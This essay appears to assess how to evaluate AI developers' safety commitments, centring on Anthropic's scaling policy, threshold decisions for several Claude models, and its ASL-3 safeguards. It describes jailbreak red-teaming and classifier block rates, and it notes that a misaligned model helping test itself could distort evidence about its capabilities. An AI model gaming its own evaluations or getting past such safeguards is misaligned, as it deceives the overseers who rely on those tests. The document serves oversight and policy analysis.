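| Finish the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Marked as achieved on 8 July |
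| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Build internal red-teaming that outperforms outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
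| Make broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

By early April, Anthropic had achieved two goals, but these were only to write an internal report and start some projects. It had said in advance that it was highly confident of achieving both. Such statements help an assessor identify goals that a company is almost certain to meet, which are weak tests.

The red-teaming goal was harder, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in it. Anthropic built an automated system to search for jailbreaks and compared its results with entries to the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The comparison tested eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 pairings. The system beat the best human entry in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties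 had taken weeks or months. The result is substantial and came almost three months early, though Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself.

The constitution goal went less well. Anthropic said it had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date while it considered which goals would be more effective. That may be reasonable, but the company had promised not to weaken goals merely because it couldn't meet them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so here.

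In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI valued the transparency of the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting by the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and that even what it still called commitments did not count as such.

Readers can also use the dates to check whether safeguards are due before the capability is expected. In the Roadmap, Anthropic said its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. But its target for broad security improvements was July 2027, so by its own dates the capability might arrive before those improvements.

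Anthropic said it had reached the threshold sooner than that. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on the models and pace of progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models. Three weeks earlier, the last three goals in the table were all open.

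A developer that runs short of time can get more by slowing down. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 30 November) reported that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. A delay of that length is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a report on time, so it is better evidence of resolve. The number of issues also suggests how much work had remained. At the same time, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

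### Outside audit

Outside reviewers can test a developer's claims against evidence that the public never sees. But Anthropic's duty to obtain such a review is itself largely an if-then commitment. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

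When a review takes place, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive an almost unredacted report and may publish their disagreements if they protect confidential information. Separately, Anthropic must commission a third party about once a year to assess whether the company has followed its main procedures. That assessment would reveal a late report, but it doesn't cover whether Anthropic's judgements about risk were sound.

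METR's work in 2026 better illustrates what an audit can add. NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that Anthropic invited METR to interview employees and gave it internal data over about 11 weeks. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor should look for this sort of public disagreement, because a reviewer trying to please the company would be less likely to voice it.

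Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take much of its reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reasons are credible, but they also suit the company, and only someone who has seen the redacted material can weigh them.

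In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could in principle see whether Anthropic was preparing to keep its commitment long before a formal report came out. The arrangement is voluntary, so an assessor should find out who can end it and what the evaluators may publish.

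### Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

Legal duties can give developers more reason to keep their commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must write a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks and keep their models adequately secure. Illinois' SB 315 is another attempt to hold developers to the frameworks they publish. It is unclear whether any regulator has yet penalised a developer for departing from its framework, and until one does, nobody can know what penalties developers will face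 in practice.

An assessor also has to find out which document the law covers. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU. Its separate Preparedness Framework still describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two overlap, but if a promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might be able to break it without departing from its legal framework.

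Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its RSP. thezvi reported that Calvin called it weaker than the RSP and complained that it contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. If Calvin is right, this legal framework has no binding rules for the setting where automated research would first become dangerous.

### A checklist for the period before the trigger

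1. List the duties that already apply, with their dates. Count a serious or repeated breach heavily against the developer, and give little credit for a clean record.
2. After each breach, check whether the developer changed its conduct or only the rule.
3. Ask whether it has specified, staffed and tested the next level's safeguards, and whether anyone could build them.
4. Compare the date on which it expects to finish them with its own forecast of when a model will reach the threshold.
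5. Grade its dated goals against their original wording, and give more weight to those it might well have missed.
6. Look for costly choices that it would not have made for commercial reasons.
7. Find out what outside reviewers saw, whether they disagreed with the developer, and what it stopped them from publishing.
8. Check that the promise appears in the document that the law covers, and whether a regulator has ever enforced it.

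## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been reached

Someone has to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because this can't be observed directly, and it is usually the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. An if-then commitment can therefore stay untriggered because the model falls short of the threshold, or only because the developer decided that it does.

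### From test results to a determination

Anthropic described its procedure when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three of its teams tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, looked for flaws in the report, and the company consulted outside experts about the final results. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

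Staff make choices that affect the decision before anyone signs it. A threshold usually describes an ability that nobody can test directly before a release, such as doing the whole of a junior researcher's job, so testers use shorter tasks as stand-ins. Anthropic calls these "rule-out" evaluations. A model that fails them is probably well short of the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model has reached it.

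Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability (called elicitation), because a score shows only the least that a model can do. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions without safety training, which seldom refuse dangerous requests, and counted the best score from any version. Even so, on one test an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) more than doubled the model's performance with the standard scaffold. If customers later build better scaffolds than the testers had, the developer will have underestimated the model. Anthropic also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests and analyse the results. It saw no significant risk in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to distort the evidence about itself.

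After testing a model, the developer has to interpret the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' safety screening. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. It may be right, but a developer that can discard a test after seeing the scores has a lot of freedom in deciding whether a threshold has been reached.

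The same two officers kept the final say when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve their decision only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Results are often unclear, so a great deal depends on what the developer must do when it doesn't know. Suppose its staff see a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Three possible rules lead to different conduct:

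| Rule | The developer acts when | What it does at 30% | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of crossing | Evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold | Nothing yet | Safeguards arrive too late |
| Failure to rule out | It can't show that the model falls short | Applies the required safeguards | It protects a model that didn't need it |
| Warning level | The model reaches a lower level that is easier to measure | Has probably begun to prepare | It prepares too early, or sets the level too high to help |

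If a developer must add safeguards only when tests prove that its model has crossed the threshold, it benefits from weak tests, because they rarely prove anything and it may never have to act. Requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out a crossing gives it a reason to test well, since it then needs good evidence to avoid the expense of safeguards. Anthropic adopted its version of this rule in October 2024, in place of tests specified in advance, and relied on it when it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

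The rule is still only as strict as the developer's standard for ruling out that the threshold has been reached. One company might require the chance to be below 1%, another might accept 40%, and both could say they had ruled it out.

A warning level is meant to give a developer time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a more dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's first policy treated the ability to survive and copy itself autonomously as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made that ability a "checkpoint", which would lead to further tests while staff hurried to prepare stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" have a similar purpose and are set below the capability levels that its framework treats as critical. Such a warning helps only if the developer can finish its safeguards before models get from the lower level to the higher one.

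Anthropic has since reworded its threshold for automated AI research so that it comes closer to requiring proof that a model has crossed it. Under version 3.0 of its policy, a model reaches the threshold when the company determines that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. If the evidence is unclear and Anthropic doesn't determine this, the threshold remains unmet.

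### The zone of ambiguity

Unclear results were common. Explaining why it rewrote its policy, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say with confidence that they had passed it.

Anthropic gives biology as its main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about viruses is very different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies are also slow, so by the time one ends, the company has more powerful models than the one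 studied.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, gave his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He described a "grey zone" in which a company can't argue that risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic had been in this zone since May 2025. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of the kind that ASL-3 addresses. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade governments to act.

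When it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer's decision rule matters more than the evidence. A developer will apply safeguards while the ambiguity lasts if it must rule out the danger, but not if it waits for proof. Anthropic said it had taken the precautionary course in such cases. It also noted that a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking rivals and governments to take expensive measures.

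### AI R&D-4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Lower scores would have let Anthropic easily rule out AI R&D-4, the full automation of a junior researcher's job, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could do the job with the scaffolding available then or soon, though some thought it already could with a sufficiently powerful scaffold.

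Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged on its policy page that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For example, staff estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026).

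Outsiders learned how the survey worked from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review covered the February report, in which Anthropic used the same survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found several problems:

- Employees had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%".
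- Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their replies, but did not follow up in the same way with those who had given reassuring answers.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, so the claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate.
- The survey introduced the key question as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards low estimates.

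The "<50%" option is the most serious flaw if the developer must rule the threshold out. An employee who saw a 45% chance that the model met the threshold would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 1% chance. Even if every employee had ticked it, there could still have been a substantial chance that the model met the threshold, which a rule-out is supposed to exclude. METR also doubted that employees could judge this well, because its own trials had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

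The follow-up is harder to assess. Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. But a company that checks only the unwelcome answers will tend to correct overestimates of a model's capabilities and miss underestimates.

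METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the terms of the pilot, but it did not, and requested no redactions.

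The determination was probably right, but Anthropic published poor evidence for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also accepted the release under ASL-3 but complained that the system for deciding such questions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

This determination mattered much less than one might expect, because Anthropic had met or promised to meet both of AI R&D-4's requirements. The first was ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. The second was a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write risk reports to the AI R&D-4 standard for all frontier models more capable than that one, so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after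 the model's launch. This was close to precautionary activation, and it is better evidence of good faith than the survey. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy dropped AI R&D-4.

### CB-2 and Claude Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 decision on Mythos 5.1 concerned CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the wording Anthropic had adopted that May, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing these weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team could take such a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

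Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. To assess the next model, Mythos 5.1, it used automated tests, expert ratings and a planning exercise.

Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests. In one, the company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences, and the model had to predict how other sequences would score and design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning and biology. On average, the model beat their 75th percentile at both prediction and design, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best of them. In the other test, the model used its own knowledge to predict which altered virus shells would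 assemble correctly, and did better than a simple application of a specialised protein model. Anthropic considers success on such tests necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

The decision therefore rested on human judgement. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated its help 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

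Three chemists are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially when they disagree this much. If one in five qualified chemists could get a world-class insight from the model, the chance that three chosen at random would all fail to get one is 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten chemists, it would fall to about 11%. In Mayo's terms, finding no 4s in such a small group is not a severe test of the claim that the model can't replace a leading specialist.

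The planning exercise gave more direct evidence on whether a model can replace scarce experts, and its result was less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with its partner, Frontier Design Group, that the teams without experts had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

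This exercise does not prove that the model had reached CB-2. The teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work, the experts were not necessarily world-leading, and they noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed. But Anthropic could have cited the exercise as a reason to declare the threshold reached.

Anthropic instead based its decision on four weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it had poor strategic judgement, accepting weak plans and dismissing obstacles until someone challenged it. It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found. It also misjudged how much precision scientific work required, presenting guesses as firm figures and proposing plans that ignored limits on space and staff. These weaknesses are obstacles to replacing a top scientist. Anthropic found that better prompts and software partly reduced the problems, but the model still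 lacked new ideas and had gaps in its knowledge.

The red-teamers generally used an earlier version of the model without safety training, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. If so, the experts may have underrated the released model. Anthropic had seen similar weaknesses in the final version and lowered its confidence only modestly.

The model's budget on the RNA test raises a further doubt about elicitation. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing with its tools and a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), to match people who had two to three hours. When Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model, its results improved on every measure. The tighter budget makes the comparison with people fairer, but a well-resourced attacker would not have to keep to it. This doubt matters less than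 the shortage of experts, because Anthropic already accepted that the model did very well on the test.

In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, thezvi wrote that evaluations for CB-2 had drifted from formal tests to largely "vibe checks" because models kept passing the formal tests. Expert judgement can be good evidence, but outsiders can't rerun it. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. On CB-2, outside firms contributed tests and expertise, but Anthropic did not report any outside body's assessment of its conclusion. More experts and an independent review of the unpublished ratings would address most of these concerns.

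As with Opus 4.6, Anthropic partly acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. It restricted access to biology research that could also serve weapons, as it had for Mythos 5 but not for weaker models such as Opus 5. In February it had planned to respond to CB-2 itself in much the same way, by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. An assessor who looked only at the determination would miss this response.

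### The incentive not to declare

Declaring that a threshold has been reached can do a developer great harm. Karnofsky wrote that, under Anthropic's old policy, announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, such as CBRN-4, could have forced the company to pause or slow down alone. He thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he said that removing this pressure was one of his reasons for rewriting the policy.

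His account is worth taking seriously because it doesn't make his employer look good. The pressure was probably weaker for AI R&D-4, because Anthropic already had the required security and was preparing the report.

GovAI likewise concluded that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that higher thresholds had been reached, which could mislead outsiders about the risk. It saw a similar problem with the escape clause, since a developer that wanted to use the clause would have reason to argue that its model added little danger even when the model added a lot.

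This incentive makes a developer's announcement that a threshold has not been reached less informative, even if nobody lies. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider sees a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Because tests are imperfect, a candid developer would announce "not reached" 95% of the time if the model had not crossed the threshold and 30% of the time if it had. That announcement should lower the outsider's estimate of a crossing to 24%. A developer under pressure might announce "not reached" 98% of the time if the model had not crossed the threshold and 80% of the time if it had, so its announcement should lower the estimate only to 45%.

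A developer can avoid triggering its commitment without changing the wording. Once a model passes a test, the developer can treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for reaching the threshold, and rely instead on the opinions of its staff or a few experts. It can interpret "fully automate" or "functionally substitute" so strictly that a model with any remaining weakness doesn't qualify. It can ask people who give alarming answers to reconsider. Anthropic did some version of each of these with Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5.1, and each choice was defensible. But a developer determined never to trigger its commitment could make the same choices and might publish much the same reasoning.

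One way to judge a developer's decision about a threshold is to ask what result would have led it to declare the threshold reached, and whether it named that result before testing. Anthropic named scores that would count as notable on its automated tests for CB-2, but the model exceeded several of them without crossing the threshold. Anthropic did not publish how many experts would have had to award a 4, or how well the generalist teams would have had to do, for it to declare the threshold reached.

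Anthropic's remedy was to reduce the consequences of declaring that a threshold had been reached. Karnofsky expected the company to find it easier to be honest about risk if an unwelcome conclusion no longer had excessive consequences. He may be right, but if the consequences are small, the commitment requires little of the developer. Demanding safeguards would show the most about a developer's sincerity, but they also give it the most reason to decide that the threshold hasn't been reached.

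A developer could keep the demanding safeguards but let someone who doesn't bear their cost decide whether the threshold has been reached. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic wrote that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide for its own models.

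## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a test

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, which it had never applied to a model before. Outsiders could now compare what Anthropic did with the "then" part of its if-then commitment.

### The decision

Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the weaker ASL-2 Standard because it judged the model far enough below CBRN-3, the threshold for helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction. But the model had improved on stand-in tests for making biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards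 running before they were required, and it expected to spend time fixing the first version.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, though it did not conclude that it had. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3 protections because that model's gains were more modest. Anthropic's policy also required it to determine whether any model released under ASL-3 needed ASL-4, and it determined that Opus 4 did not. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return to ASL-2 protections if they proved sufficient.

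It is unclear whether Anthropic was keeping a promise or doing more than it had promised. Its announcement presented the step as voluntary, saying that its policy allowed it to deploy a model under the higher standard even if it was not sure the model needed it. But the announcement also said that the policy required the higher standard whenever Anthropic had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. These accounts can both be true, because Anthropic chose ASL-3 early and the test results then made that choice compulsory. As far as outsiders know, the company never had to choose between keeping its promise and selling a finished model, because it had already started preparing.

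### What the standard required

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. To show that it had them, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria:

1. Map the ways in which an attacker could misuse the system to cause a catastrophe.
2. Build several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
3. Show by red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent and seriously dangerous help.
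4. Find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they don't meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm.
5. State in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted level of risk, and review its performance regularly.
6. Set conditions for giving trusted users a less protected version, with other controls that provide equivalent assurance.
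7. Document how the model will meet these criteria on partners' platforms.

None of the criteria contains a number, so Anthropic had to decide how much protection was enough. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company acknowledged that people could reasonably read the standard in several ways. It chose to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" along those paths. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attempt. It argued that the standard's call for monitoring and rapid repair would make little sense if no attack was ever supposed to succeed.

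This is a fair argument against demanding perfection, but the red-teaming criterion requires making it highly unlikely that attackers get consistent help, which is a stricter standard than a significant obstacle. Anthropic also published its interpretation at the same time as the evidence that it had met the standard, so nobody outside the company could have objected to the interpretation first.

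Anthropic's reading also depended on how it expected an attack to unfold. After consulting biosecurity experts, it assumed that a non-expert would need detailed guidance through dozens of queries over weeks or months. Models already refused most such requests, so the attacker would need a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets past the defences on nearly any question in the field. When Anthropic first wrote the commitment, such jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company set out to end this easy access, but did not try to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It admitted that some attackers might get what they needed in a short exchange, and that its protection against them was weaker.

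### The classifiers and their results

The main new safeguard was "Constitutional Classifiers", the real-time filters that Anthropic had planned in October 2024. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, which it called a constitution. It then had a model generate example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

Anthropic also introduced the slower monitors from that plan and the exemptions for vetted customers. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

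The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it was considering extending the classifiers to some of these.

The best evidence from human attackers came from tests of earlier classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. In a public challenge, the company asked people to get answers to eight such questions. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four spent an estimated average of 50 hours, and at least 33 hours each. In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent a total of over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

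Anthropic argued that even successful jailbreaks made the answers worse, and its scores support this for seven of the eight questions. On the other question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than those of a model without safeguards. Across all eight questions, the average scores of the jailbroken answers add up to about 70% of the total for the model without safeguards. The rules of the challenge probably explain part of the difference, since contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

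Fifty hours of skilled work would deter most people who want to misuse a model, but it is less of an obstacle to the attacker Anthropic had in mind, who would spend weeks or months on the project. Anthropic's argument that its protections would work against that attacker therefore depended on someone else finding and reporting the same jailbreak first, so that the company could block it.

Before the release, Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers that it was preparing to deploy:

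| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a set of difficult virology questions | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks, in 10,000 variations | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had worked in bounty testing of an early version | 98.3% |

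The lower figures for the two public sets are less alarming than they look, because those sets leave out the most hazardous questions and a well-aimed classifier should let some of the remaining material through. The higher figures show that the classifiers could stop attacks Anthropic already knew about, which is easier than stopping new ones. They blocked more of the bounty attacks than an earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming and blocked 93.1%. But Anthropic warned that the deployed classifiers might be easier to beat than those the public had attacked, because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms. Bounty hunters and other testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company said it had remedies.

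How quickly Anthropic could repair its safeguards mattered as much as how strong they were at first. In one test, Anthropic had a language model write variations on known attacks and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on a test of advanced biology, up from 17.9%.

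Anthropic made one prediction that could later count against it. It expected effective and publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That allows 37 to 73 days a year when anyone who looked could find one. Intermittent access would hinder an attacker who needs steady help for months, but the attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked.

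The burden on ordinary users was modest. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind the method, Sharma and colleagues reported that an improved version refused an extra 0.38% of normal traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Those figures are for a research system. Anthropic gave no number for the version it deployed and described the extra computing as moderate.

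### The security controls

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded roughly ten non-state groups with resources or backing on the scale of a state, as well as state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls. Anyone who needed access to the weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. Staff laptops would run only software from an approved list, and changes to sensitive code needed extra review.

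Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data the most unusual control. A large model's weights form a huge file, so a thief who has broken into the system still needs time to copy them out. If, for illustration, the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about nine days, and staff would have that long to notice. The limits were preliminary at launch, and Anthropic said only that it expected them to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

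Anthropic published much less evidence for its security controls than for its classifiers. It reported that 5.2% of employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", and said this met the standard's expectation of 5–10%. The figure is barely inside the range, and it depends on which jobs count as adjacent. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic published neither their findings nor any measure of how well the finished controls resisted attack. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Every large organisation has some exceptions, but an outsider can't tell how much protection Anthropic had without knowing how many there were and what they covered.

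### The amendment of 14 May

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed the security requirement in what it called a minor revision. Until then, the only insider threat the policy had explicitly excluded from the requirement was the "highly sophisticated state-compromised insider". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

How minor the change was depends on the new definition of a sophisticated insider. Version 2.2 defines one as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covered theft by other employees, who had the least opportunity to steal the weights.

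Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the launch. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could access them. If the phrase covered everyone who worked with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals if it was not protected against its own staff, because criminals commonly hack an employee's account and use that person's access. Employees could also no longer ask themselves how easily they could steal the weights and treat a worrying answer as a sign that Anthropic had fallen short of its policy.

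According to Greenblatt, Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the dangers of AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, don't depend on theft. He partly accepted the first point, but said that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread to people who wanted weapons. On AI R&D-4, he thought a stolen model could help a less careful developer speed up its own research. He added that ASL-3 security would have to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic had set very high.

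His most serious charge was that Anthropic might have broken its policy before it changed it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it.
2. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4.
3. It narrowed the security requirement shortly before the launch, and the likeliest reason for doing so is that its controls did not meet the old version.
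4. If it reached the conclusion about Opus 4 before 14 May, it may therefore have held the model for a time without the security that the policy then demanded.

Greenblatt did not claim to have proved this and offered several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or kept the weights only in especially secure storage until the change. A late review might have exposed a weakness, which the company covered with a stopgap while it amended the policy. Or Anthropic might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May. That would have kept it in compliance, but Greenblatt hoped it wasn't true, because delaying an evaluation until an easier rule was in place would be especially bad.

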